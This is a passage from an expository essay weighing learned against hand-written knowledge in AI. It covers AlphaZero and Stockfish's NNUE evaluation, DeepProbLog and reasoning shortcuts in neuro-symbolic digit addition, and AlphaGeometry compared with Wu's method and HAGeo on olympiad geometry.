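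AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips generating the games and another 64 training the network. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. During training, it discovered all 12 of the most common human openings by itself. Silver and colleagues list the chess knowledge they supplied: the rules, the grid layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games. The list doesn't include king safety, pawn structure or the value of a queen.

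### The matches against Stockfish

In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement quoted in Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Each program had one minute per move. Most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game, as The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) pointed out, and Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time at critical moments. Romstad also objected that the version of Stockfish was a year old, ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions.

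DeepMind held a second match between AlphaZero and Stockfish under better conditions. According to DeepMind (2018), each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. chess24 reports that Stockfish ran in the same configuration as in the computer world championship. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version given a strong opening book (a store of prepared opening moves).

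Elo ratings make the two results comparable. A player who scores a share s of the points, with a draw counting as half a point, is 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) Elo points stronger than the opponent. AlphaZero's score of 64 percent in the first match corresponds to an advantage of 100 Elo points, and its 57.45 percent in the second to 52. The critics were therefore probably right that the conditions of the first match had hurt Stockfish, but fair conditions did not reverse the result.

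The objection that the hardware was unequal is harder to settle, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's AI chips, Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, and there is no agreed way to equalize the two. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero stayed ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and fell behind only when Stockfish had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

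AlphaZero's victories show that a program can play chess at the highest level without hand-written chess knowledge, but not that such knowledge had reached its limit, which the third step of Sutton's argument would predict. Stockfish 11, released in early 2020, still had a hand-written evaluation, and its developers rated it 150 Elo above the version that lost to AlphaZero. That gain is almost three times AlphaZero's margin in the second match, though gains against a program's own earlier versions don't carry over exactly to other opponents.

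### NNUE, a learned evaluation in a conventional program

AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in its evaluation, search and hardware, so their matches can't show how much the learned evaluation contributed. Stockfish's developers ran a much better controlled test in 2020, when they kept the program's alpha-beta search and replaced only its evaluation, using an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). Shogi (Japanese chess) programmers had invented the design.

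The main problem was speed, because alpha-beta search needs tens of millions of evaluations a second, far more than a network like AlphaZero's can deliver on an ordinary processor. NNUE solves this through its choice of inputs. Each input records whether a king and one other piece are on two particular squares, such as White's king on g1 and a black knight on f4. With 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five for each color) and 64 squares for that piece, there are 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs for each side, as ICE Industrial AI's *NNUE* explains. No input measures king safety directly, but every input includes the king's position, so the network can learn how dangerous a knight is on each square around the king.

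If there are 30 pieces on the board besides the kings, only 30 of a side's 40,960 inputs are "yes". Each of these inputs has a list of weights, and the network's first layer adds these lists together. In Stockfish's first version each list had 256 numbers, so calculating the sum from scratch took 7,680 additions. But an ordinary move changes two inputs, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it reaches. The program keeps the previous sum, subtracts one list and adds another, which takes 512 operations. It recalculates the sum from scratch only when a king moves, and only for that king's side. The remaining layers are small. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish with NNUE could examine more than 50 million positions a second, half as many as before.

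Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes a test of 60,000 fast games between the hand-written and learned evaluations. The network won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, scoring 63 percent, an advantage of 93 Elo. In 40,000 longer games, its advantage was 89 Elo. The program played much better with the network, even though the network halved its speed. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, released that September, was about 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11. Part of that gain came from adjusting the rest of the program to suit the network.

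The first networks still depended partly on human knowledge. They learned to predict the scores that a conventional engine, using the hand-written evaluation, gave to millions of positions after searching several moves ahead. A network could still surpass the hand-written evaluation, because the search made the training scores more accurate than those the evaluation gave on its own.

This reliance shrank over the following years. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess from the rules, using AlphaZero's method. For Stockfish 14, the Leela team supplied billions of positions scored by Leela, and Stockfish's developers combined them with billions scored by Stockfish. Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network.

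### How the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's developers kept the hand-written evaluation at first because it was faster than the network. A patch in August 2020 used the network only when material was fairly balanced. When one side was far ahead, a rough estimate was good enough, so the program used the hand-written function. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the patch made the program up to 10 percent faster and 20 Elo stronger than it was with the network alone.

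After Stockfish 12, the developers froze the hand-written evaluation. They hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but after five more releases they had found nothing they could use. Meanwhile the networks kept improving. The hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker by the time the developers removed it, according to the project's documentation as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

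They deleted it in July 2023. It made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and the developers' note, which NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces, calls it "probably the best of its class". They measured the cost of the deletion in three tests of 100,000 games each:

| Test | Wins without the old code | Losses | Draws | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,916 | 25,592 | 49,492 | −2.4 |
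| 2 | 25,010 | 25,512 | 49,478 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 25,673 | 26,162 | 48,165 | −1.7 |

With so many games, these losses are almost certainly real, but they are tiny. In the first test, the shortened program scored 49.7 percent instead of 50. The developers decided that 2 Elo did not justify maintaining a quarter of the code. DEC's engineers had faced the same kind of maintenance burden with XCON, but they had no learned replacement.

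The deletion had another drawback that these tests could not measure. A hand-written evaluation can show how much of a score comes from king safety and how much from pawn structure, which helps a player understand it. NNUE produces only the total. In the TalkChess forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, amchess (2023) complained that most chess programmers cared only about playing strength, and said his own program, ShashChess, would keep the old function to help people improve their play.

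Stockfish still needed a fast, rough estimate, so in September 2023 a developer added a function that only counts material. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the hand-written evaluation, and it introduced a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to judge. It was up to 27 Elo stronger than its predecessor. The release also had an improved main network, so the gain doesn't show that the hand-written evaluation had made the program weaker. Stockfish 19, the current version, was released in September 2026 and is up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18. It no longer has the small network, which played some positions badly.

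### The human knowledge that remains

Lombardo (2024), in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*, writes that these networks displaced hand-written functions "without the need of human knowledge". This is true of the weights, but people still design the inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Threats and pawn structure were long part of hand-written evaluation, but developers now decide only whether to include them as inputs, and training determines how much they count. Both releases were considerably stronger than the ones before, but they also included better training, so it is unclear how much the new inputs contributed.

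The search still contains much more human knowledge. In null-move pruning, for example, the program checks what would happen if it passed, giving its opponent two moves in a row. If its position would still be very good, it stops examining that line. This relies on the fact that moving is nearly always better than passing in chess. The method fails in certain endgames where every available move worsens the player's position, so programmers wrote an exception for positions where this seems likely. Other rules make the program search a move less deeply if it comes late in the list of moves, or more deeply if it gives check. Experts propose these rules, but the project adopts a change only if it does well in a test that can run to tens of thousands of games.

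AlphaZero used none of these rules, though Silver and colleagues thought some of them might have made it stronger. Stockfish won the eighteenth season of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2020 and has won every season since, several times by beating Leela in the final. The two programs run on different hardware, so these results are not a controlled comparison of their search methods. They do mean that the strongest chess program is still a hybrid, as Deep Blue was, although its evaluation is now learned.

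Stockfish can also use endgame tables, which list the best move in every position with up to seven pieces. A program, rather than an expert, creates these tables from the rules of chess by starting from all the final positions and working backwards. A correctly computed table is never wrong about the positions it covers, whereas a grandmaster's rule of thumb or a network's estimate can be.

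## Digit addition: training a neural network with a logical rule

Researchers who train neural networks with logical rules usually start with a simple test, in which a program looks at two images of handwritten digits and gives their sum. The training examples are labeled only with the sum, not with the individual digits, so an image of a 3 next to an image of a 5 is labeled 8. The designers supply the rule of addition, and the network has to learn to recognize the digits.

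### How a sum becomes a training signal

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *DeepProbLog*, along with a programming language of the same name. In DeepProbLog, the programmer writes the rule as a short logic program: two images add up to Z if the network reads the first as A and the second as B, and A + B = Z. The network gives each possible digit a probability, so the program calculates the probability of the correct sum. For every pair of digits with that sum, it multiplies the two digits' probabilities, then adds up the results.

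Suppose the correct sum is 3. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 for "1" and 0.3 for "2", and the second image 0.4 for "1" and 0.6 for "2". Two pairs make 3, so

P(sum = 3) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54

and the loss is −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.62. The pair "1, 2" accounts for 0.42 of the 0.54, or 78 percent. If the sum is 3, then, the first image is a 1 with probability 0.78, and the second is a 2 with the same probability. Gradient descent moves the network's readings towards these figures. It raises "1" for the first image, which was at 0.7, and "2" for the second, which was at 0.6. The push is stronger on the second image because its reading was further off.

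An untrained network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. A sum of 3 only pushes both images towards the digits 0 to 3, because four pairs of digits add up to 3. Sums of 0 and 18 are more informative, because each has only one possible pair (two 0s and two 9s, respectively). Once the network recognises a 0, a sum of 1 helps it recognise a 1, and so on.

LeCun's objection rests on the difficulty that a rule which is either true or false gives training no slope to follow. This method avoids that difficulty because the probability that the rule holds changes smoothly with the network's parameters.

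*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) instead turns a rule into a penalty, as in Kautz's fifth class. This penalty, the semantic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. For the two digits above, it is also 0.62. But the designer chooses a weight for it and adds it to an ordinary loss, and after training the network predicts the sum without using the rule. The network can therefore give a sum that contradicts the digits it predicts, which DeepProbLog cannot do. The semantic loss also uses a simpler logic, without variables, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains. DeepProbLog's rules can contain variables, so one rule covers any two images.

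Logic Tensor Networks replace the probability with a degree of truth. Abductive learning works backwards from the correct sum. It finds the pair of digits that adds up to that sum and is closest to the network's reading, then trains the network using that pair as the labels for the images.

### How much data the rule saves

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, a longer paper from 2019, compares DeepProbLog with a convolutional network that had to learn the sums without the rule. The table gives the average percentage of correct sums on new images.

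| Numbers to add | Training examples | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| One digit each | 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| One digit each | 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |
| Two digits each | 15,000 | 95.2 | 60.9 |
| Two digits each | 1,500 | 87.2 | 1.3 |
| Two digits each | 150 | 72.7 | 0.8 |

On single digits, DeepProbLog did almost as well with 3,000 examples as the plain network did with 30,000. DeepProbLog only has to recognise ten digits, while the plain network has to learn the sums of 100 pairs. With two-digit numbers there are 10,000 pairs, and the plain network learned almost nothing from 1,500 examples. When the researchers replaced 60 percent of the single-digit training sums with random numbers, DeepProbLog still got 92.9 percent of the test sums right, compared with 52.7 percent for the plain network.

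The rule also made the trained network reusable. The researchers took the network trained on single-digit sums and changed the program to add two-digit numbers. With no further training, the system got 93.4 percent of the sums right.

Part of DeepProbLog's lead came from comparison with a weak baseline. The plain network received the two images as one picture, so its design didn't reflect the fact that a 3 looks the same on the left as on the right. Manhaeve and colleagues also tried a network that applied the same layers to each image separately. It learned faster and was more accurate than the first network, but was still less accurate than DeepProbLog. The results are strong evidence that a correct rule can reduce the amount of training data needed, but they don't show that the rule is necessary. With 30,000 examples, even the weaker network came within four percentage points of DeepProbLog's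 accuracy on single-digit addition.

Xu and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, that each image belongs to exactly one category. A network can use this rule to learn from unlabelled images, because the loss penalizes it for being undecided about their category. With 100 labelled digits and thousands of unlabelled ones, the rule raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. But a standard penalty on uncertain predictions, with no logic in it, reached 96.3 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on the rule's logical form. When the network had labels for all the images, the rule made practically no difference.

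### The cost of exact calculation

The rule saves data but can require a lot of computation, because the program has to account for every way of making a sum. There are six ways to make 13 from two digits and 64 ways to make 135 from two two-digit numbers. Each further digit multiplies the possibilities by ten, so a sum of two 15-digit numbers can have around 10¹⁵, as van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI*. DeepProbLog compiles the rule into a circuit that avoids repeating shared parts of the calculation, but its running time still grew about a hundredfold with each extra digit, and it timed out on four-digit numbers.

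A-NeSI, van Krieken and colleagues' own method, replaces the exact calculation with a second neural network that estimates the answer:

1. A program makes up digit probabilities like those the first network might produce.
2. It draws digits at random according to these probabilities and adds them with the ordinary rule.
3. The second network learns to predict the sum from the made-up probabilities, one digit at a time.
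4. The first network trains on real images, with the second network standing in for the exact calculation.

The second network needs no images, since the rule can generate as many practice sums as necessary. On 15-digit numbers, A-NeSI got about 76 percent of the sums right. A network that read single digits with 99 percent accuracy would read all 30 digits in a sum correctly only 74 percent of the time, so the approximation seems to have reduced accuracy very little. A-NeSI did worse on problems whose structure suited it less. It correctly judged whether a 9 × 9 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On a 30 × 30 map from a computer game, it found the easiest path in only 17 percent of cases. *CTSketch* (2025) tests a different approximation on sums of up to 1,024 single digits.

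Long addition also has an exact solution that takes less computation, the method children learn at school. *Π-NeSy* (2025) contrasts methods that list all possible sums with methods that work out one digit of the sum at a time and carry the remainder. Each column then has at most 200 combinations (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry), so fifteen columns have at most 3,000 in total. The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on how the designer writes the rule, and not every rule can be divided this neatly.

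### Right sums from wrong digits

A network can satisfy the rule while misreading every digit. Suppose the training examples contain only "1 and 2" and "2 and 1", both with the label 3. A network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 gets all the sums right. Its loss is zero, so gradient descent doesn't correct the mistake. The mistake appears only when the program is given two 1s and outputs 4. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and they use the term "concepts" for the intermediate readings, which here are the digits.

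A few well-chosen training examples can remove shortcuts, whereas more examples of the same kind do not. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) discuss a training set with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. One shortcut is to read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, which still gives the right totals. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The network can only get 5 + 5 = 10 right by reading 5 correctly. Once 5 is fixed, 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 3 = 8 determine 4 and 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 then determines 2.

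The full addition test includes pairs of the same digit, for every digit. If the network reads each image separately and treats all 7s alike, only the correct reading of 7 makes 7 + 7 come to 14. The standard test therefore has no shortcuts for such a network, which makes it easier than many of the problems it is supposed to represent.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* had already reported shortcuts on other tasks. One task used three images, the third showing the sum of the first two. Without an extra penalty, the network soon classified every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. In another task, two networks trained on pictures of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". Of 100 runs, 11 learned heads and tails as intended, 33 found another solution that fitted the labels equally well, and 56 found no solution. With ten extra examples that also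 gave one coin's side, 92 runs learned the intended solution.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how common shortcuts are. They trained networks on all 100 pairs of digits, using DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, and kept 30 runs of each that fitted the sums almost perfectly. When the network could look at both images together, it learned a shortcut in 97 percent of the runs with DeepProbLog, 83 percent with the semantic loss and 100 percent with Logic Tensor Networks. When it had to read each image separately, it learned no shortcuts in any of the runs.

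Reading the images separately was not enough when the examples were unrepresentative. In a second experiment, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then exchange even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three methods had F1 scores of 85, 99 and 98 on the sums, but close to zero on the digits. The next table shows how three remedies changed the digit scores. The first is to label some of the digits. The second is an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all ten digits about equally often. The third, reconstruction, requires the network to redraw the images from its readings, which is hard if it reads two different digits as the same one.

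| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Some digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Labels, entropy penalty and reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked, and even combinations did little to help with the semantic loss. Training on a second task with the same digits can work better. In a separate test, networks that learned only sums from three pairs of digits had digit scores of zero, while networks that learned sums and products together scored above 98 with all three methods. But the second task must rule out the first one's shortcuts, and such a task may not exist outside arithmetic.

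### What shortcuts mean for checking

Reasoning shortcuts most weaken the claim that encoded knowledge makes a system easier to check. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time, but its explanation is wrong. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at people. A formal proof that the car stops for pedestrians would not prevent this, because it would cover only what the network classifies as a pedestrian.

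They found the same problem with real driving scenes, where a system has to choose actions such as stopping or turning left based on 21 yes/no concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. When the researchers also trained it on concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Another model, which combined its concepts in a weighted sum with no logical rules, scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts. The rules therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, but they did guarantee that DeepProbLog would never recommend stopping and moving forward at once, a real benefit that shortcuts don't remove.

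Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but much of the method's appeal was that it avoided this work. Some checks take less effort. Before training, a program can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows. After training, engineers can compare several networks that fit the data equally well. If the networks assign different concepts to the same input, at least one has probably learned a shortcut, although matching concepts may also be wrong.

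In much of the newer work, researchers try to predict when shortcuts will occur. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as being able to swap 1 and 2 without violating any constraint. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) builds on this idea and examines which of the possible shortcuts a network's architecture and training produce. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in one matrix, and find that how a designer connects the rules to the network strongly affects shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues still consider finding an effective remedy that needs few labels an open problem.

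### Tests on real tasks

The rule of addition is exact and complete, and takes no effort to obtain. Few rules in medicine or law are like that. Chiatti and colleagues cite DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks to argue that encoded knowledge can greatly reduce the need for data, so their argument relies partly on artificial tests like this one.

Comparisons on more realistic tasks are less favorable. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed work on language and vision from 2017 to 2024. They set aside artificial tasks that researchers had tailored to their own methods, and compared seven neuro-symbolic systems with purely neural competitors on established benchmarks. The neural systems won five of the seven comparisons, by between 3.7 and 20 points. One of the two neuro-symbolic wins is doubtful, because that system was scored on how often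 its two top-ranked answers were correct, while its competitor, GPT-3.5, was scored on ordinary accuracy. The other winning system led by 10.8 points at finding relations between the people, places and things mentioned in a document.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the rules, since the competing systems also differed in their networks and training data. A more controlled comparison involved a neural network that works out the structure of conversations. Adding a logical penalty helped when labelled data were scarce, but a simpler version of the network performed better with more labelled data. Xu and colleagues' rule about categories also stopped helping once the network had enough labels.

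Nobody can yet reliably predict when a rule will help. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) argue that, to help, encoded knowledge has to agree with the data and provide something the network could not easily learn from them. They add that the field has no general conditions that guarantee both.

Rules should have the best chance of meeting that requirement when there are very few patients to learn from. Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026), in *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, trained a small network to detect cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver, from the MRI scans of only 19 patients. They added clinical knowledge in three ways: by choosing the input features, by penalizing the network for breaking clinical rules, and by training it on inputs altered using those rules. Using clinical knowledge to choose the features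 gave consistently better results than radiomics, an approach that computes many measurements from each image. The logical penalty and the altered inputs brought only small gains, which varied widely depending on which patients were used for training and testing.

With 19 patients, one diagnosis more or less changes the accuracy by about five percentage points, so the small gains could easily be due to chance. Choosing the features worked better, plausibly because it removes possible solutions before training starts, like the expert who settled 80 of the 100 choices in the learning-theory example. A penalty only discourages some solutions and leaves them all available, and 19 patients may be too few for the network to choose well among them.

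## Olympiad geometry: a symbolic engine with and without a neural network

The rules of plane geometry are as exact as those of addition, but geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad can be hard even for the world's best high-school students. A proof may need a point that the problem doesn't mention, and there are infinitely many points to choose from. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, derives facts with hand-written rules and uses a neural network to suggest extra points. Other researchers have since tried simpler ways of choosing points, and their results suggest that the network contributes less to the system's success than was first thought.

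### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine has two halves, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. One half applies a fixed list of geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y", taken from earlier geometry programs. The other half writes the known equalities between angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and works out what follows from them. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d it derives b = d, because b and d are both halfway between a and c. The engine alternates between the two halves until neither produces anything new, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. If the statement to be proved is among the results, the problem is solved.

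If the symbolic engine doesn't find a proof, a language model suggests one extra point, and the engine starts again with that point in the diagram. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC and does not reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests D, the midpoint of BC.
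3. The engine now has BD = DC, and it knows that B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides: AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD, which they share. The triangles are therefore congruent.
5. The angle at B in the first triangle equals the angle at C in the second. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C in the original triangle.

The network supplies only step 2. A person can prove the same theorem without an extra point, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, so whether an extra point is necessary depends on the engine as well as the problem. Harder problems need more points, and AlphaGeometry's proof for Problem 3 of the 2015 olympiad uses three.

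The network learned to suggest points from examples that the engine had produced. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, and the engine derived what followed from each. For every derived fact, the program traced which conditions the proof had used. If the proof depended on a point that was not needed to state the fact, the program moved that point from the problem into the solution, so the network had to learn to supply it. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which had extra points, without using any human solutions. Nobody had to write down how to choose a point, but all of the training data came from hand-written rules of deduction.

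### The first results

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 onwards. The engine alone solved 14. When GPT-4 suggested the extra points, the engine solved 15, and with 18 hand-written heuristics it solved 18. These heuristics came from an older program by Shang-Ching Chou and his colleagues. When OA and OB are perpendicular and equally long, for example, one heuristic extends the line AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. With its own language model, AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems. Trinh and colleagues estimated that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 and an average silver medallist 22.9.

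The comparison with the heuristics was reasonably fair, because both systems used the same engine and the heuristics ran on 250 parallel processors for an hour and a half. It suggests that the engine could solve seven more problems with learned suggestions than with hand-written ones. On an easier set of 231 problems the gap was proportionally much smaller, with about 228 solved using learned suggestions and 213 using the heuristics.

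One of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, which reduces its score to 24. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that the ninth step of the proof for Problem 1 of 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line, which no earlier step had established. The faulty step came from the symbolic engine, since the language model only suggests points. Even when the rules of deduction are correct, a bug in the program that applies them can produce an invalid proof.

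### Wu's method

Trinh and colleagues had also reported a score of 10 for Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s named after the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün. The method gives every point coordinates and turns the problem into polynomial equations. Take the triangle with AB = AC again, and suppose the goal is to prove that the line from A to the midpoint D is perpendicular to BC. Put B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0), D at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The condition AB = AC becomes

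x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y², or 4x − 4 = 0

and the goal becomes x − 1 = 0. The first expression is four times the second, so whenever one is zero the other is too, and the theorem is true. For harder problems, Wu's method reaches the same kind of conclusion by repeatedly dividing polynomials and checking whether anything is left over. It needs no extra points and no advice about what usually works in geometry. In principle it can settle all 30 test problems, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and the result is not a proof that a person can follow.

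Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, repeated the test with different software and solved 15 problems on a laptop, 14 of them in less than five seconds each. Four of the 30 problems could not be entered because the software lacked the necessary constructions. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, with no neural network, solved 21 problems in at most five minutes each. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, for a combined total of 27. That total may be one too high because it relies on AlphaGeometry's announced score of 25.

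AlphaGeometry's lead over the best system without a network was therefore smaller than it had seemed. Trinh and colleagues had given Wu's method 48 hours per problem and still got a lower score, so the choice of software mattered more than the amount of computation.

### HAGeo: the same score with random points

Duan and colleagues removed the network altogether. Their system, HAGeo, has the same kind of engine as AlphaGeometry, but its engine runs about 20 times as fast, averaging 1.75 seconds on the 30 problems compared with 43 seconds for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine. When the engine fails to solve a problem, HAGeo adds a set of extra points, runs the engine again, and repeats this up to 4,096 times with different points.

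The engine alone solved 15 of the 30 problems. With extra points chosen at random, it solved 25. HAGeo then used heuristics based on a simple principle, that a point is promising if it lies on a line or circle without an obvious reason to. The program calculates coordinates for the whole diagram and looks for coincidences such as these:

- three or more lines or circles pass through one point
- the midpoint of two points lies on some other line or circle
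- the reflection of one point in another lies on some other line or circle
- the foot of a perpendicular lies on a second line.

HAGeo picks from these candidates at random and also includes some purely random constructions. With these heuristics it solved 28 problems, and an olympiad gold medallist checked the proofs by hand. The older heuristics that Trinh and colleagues had tested were a weak example of what hand-written knowledge could do, because they were fixed templates that add a point only when the diagram contains a particular pattern.

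AlphaGeometry's engine went from solving 14 problems to 24 with learned suggestions, while HAGeo's went from 15 to 25 with random points. Much of the gain that Trinh and colleagues credited to the network may therefore come from adding many points of any kind and using the engine to find which ones help. HAGeo doesn't show that the network was useless, since the network beat the older heuristics with the same engine. Nobody has reported testing the network's suggestions with HAGeo's faster engine, or random points with AlphaGeometry's slower one.

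### Why 30 problems are a weak test

A system that solves five out of six such problems on average would score 28 or more on about one test in ten by luck. The difference between 25 and 28 is therefore weak evidence that one system is better. The 30 problems are also fairly easy for olympiad problems, averaging 2.85 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 7 based on ratings by users of a Chinese mathematics platform. The test includes only problems that AlphaGeometry's formal language can express, which leaves out geometric inequalities, for example. Because the problems are public, people may unintentionally write heuristics that fit the test.

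Duan and colleagues built a larger test of 409 problems with an average difficulty of 3.47. The table shows the percentage that each system solved. HAGeo and random each have two columns, which differ in the number of attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 attempts | Random, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
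| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 87.6 | 92.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39.3 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 40.8 | 50.7 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 16.3 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| All | 409 | 43.3 | 49.9 | 53.3 | 64.3 | 70.2 |

A gap of 14 points or more on 409 problems is too large to be luck, so HAGeo's heuristics clearly beat random points. The heuristics also saved computation, since HAGeo solved more problems with 2,048 attempts than the random method did with 8,192. AlphaGeometry's low score is harder to interpret because Duan and colleagues had it follow only 16 lines of search at a time to fit the available computer, while Trinh and colleagues had used 512. Duan and colleagues also stopped each run of the engine after 60 seconds, which probably kept AlphaGeometry's slower engine from solving some problems.

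### AlphaGeometry2 and Euclid-Omni

Google DeepMind's own successor, AlphaGeometry2, improved nearly every part of the system at once. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved all 30 problems. On a set of 50 covering every olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, it solved 42, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. Its language models are larger and trained on about 300 million theorems, and it runs several searches in parallel that share the facts they prove. Its symbolic engine is more than 300 times as fast as the old one.

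The new engine also allows one point to have two names, which makes a common proof trick possible. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. The language model can suggest a point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on line b, then X′ is the same point as X, so X lies on the circle. HAGeo's engine also has this feature, but the first AlphaGeometry's engine did not.

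Chervonyi and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the system's success comes from the engine and the search. One of their language models solved 27 of the 50 problems after only 250 training steps, as many as the fully trained first version. The models also needed many tries. On 26 problems that require extra points, they solved two with only their single most likely suggestion, and nine with 32 sampled suggestions but no tree search. Two of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve call for advanced techniques that nobody had written into its engine. The engine could in theory solve these problems without them, but the proofs would be longer and need more extra points.

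*Euclid-Omni* tests how much training data the network needs. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote a new engine that follows Euclid's *Elements* more closely, and trained a language model on 100,000 generated problems. Together the engine and model solved 22 of the 30 problems. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when it trained on 20 million problems and 25 with 100 million. The reduction in training data is smaller than these figures suggest, because all 100,000 problems required extra points, while only about 9 percent of AlphaGeometry's did. The *Euclid-Omni* model had also already learned mathematics from a large body of text, whereas AlphaGeometry's much smaller network was trained from scratch.

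Li and colleagues also ablated the engine itself. Without a language model, it solved 16 of the 30 problems using both the geometric rules and the algebra, but none when either was removed.

The next table compares the four engines on the same 30 problems.

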